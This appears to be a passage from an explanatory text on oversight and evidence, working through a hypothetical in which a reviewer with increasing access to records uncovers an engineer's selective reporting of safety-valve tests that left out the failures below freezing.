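To see how these kinds of access work together, imagine a company that makes a safety valve for outdoor gas heaters. The valve's instructions allow use down to −15°C. An engineer tests the valve twelve times. It closes in time in nine tests and sticks in the other three, the only ones run below freezing. His safety report describes the nine successes, numbers them 1 to 9, and concludes that the valve is safe in all permitted conditions.

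A reviewer with only the report sees nine successes out of nine. If she compares the test temperatures with the instructions, she will notice that none of the tests was run below freezing. That is a good reason to ask for a cold test, but she can't tell whether the engineer ran no cold tests or left some out of the report.

If she also has the laboratory sheets the report cites, she can check all nine and will find no errors. By this measure, the report is more accurate than most medical articles.

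The laboratory's logbook lists all twelve tests. The reviewer can now see that the valve stuck in a quarter of them, and that the engineer left out exactly the three failures. If he had left out three tests at random, the chance of this would have been

$$\frac{1}{\binom{12}{3}} = \frac{1}{220}$$

However, he may have had a reason unrelated to the results. He tells her that the pressure gauge was faulty during those three tests.

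She asks for the test plan, the gauge's calibration records and the earlier drafts. The plan requires engineers to repeat any test with a faulty gauge. According to the calibration records, the gauge was faulty in all three failed tests and two of the successful ones. The engineer repeated none of them and kept the two successes, so the gauge can't be his real reason for leaving out the failures. If he had applied his rule evenly, he would have reported seven tests, all successful.

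The first draft described all twelve tests and recommended a warning against using the heater below freezing. A manager then wrote that the launch couldn't wait, and the next draft had nine tests and no warning. The drafts give the reviewer strong evidence that the tests were reported selectively. But the engineer's first conclusion depended on the evidence. If anybody's conclusion was fixed, it was probably the manager's, though even he might have delayed the launch if the valve had stuck ten times.

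The reviewer still doesn't know whether the valve works in the cold, because the gauge really was faulty. So she pays another team to test it ten times at −15°C with a new gauge. If it sticks in four tests, the company has to redesign the valve or restrict its use. If it closes every time, the valve is probably more reliable than the logbook suggested, since a valve that sticks a quarter of the time would pass all ten tests only about 6% of the time. In that case, the engineer's conclusion may have been right, even though he selected the evidence for it.

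An engineer who expected the reviewer to see the logbook and the drafts could have avoided running any cold tests. All his records would then agree with his report. The reviewer could still notice the missing temperatures, but she would need new tests to find out that the valve sticks.
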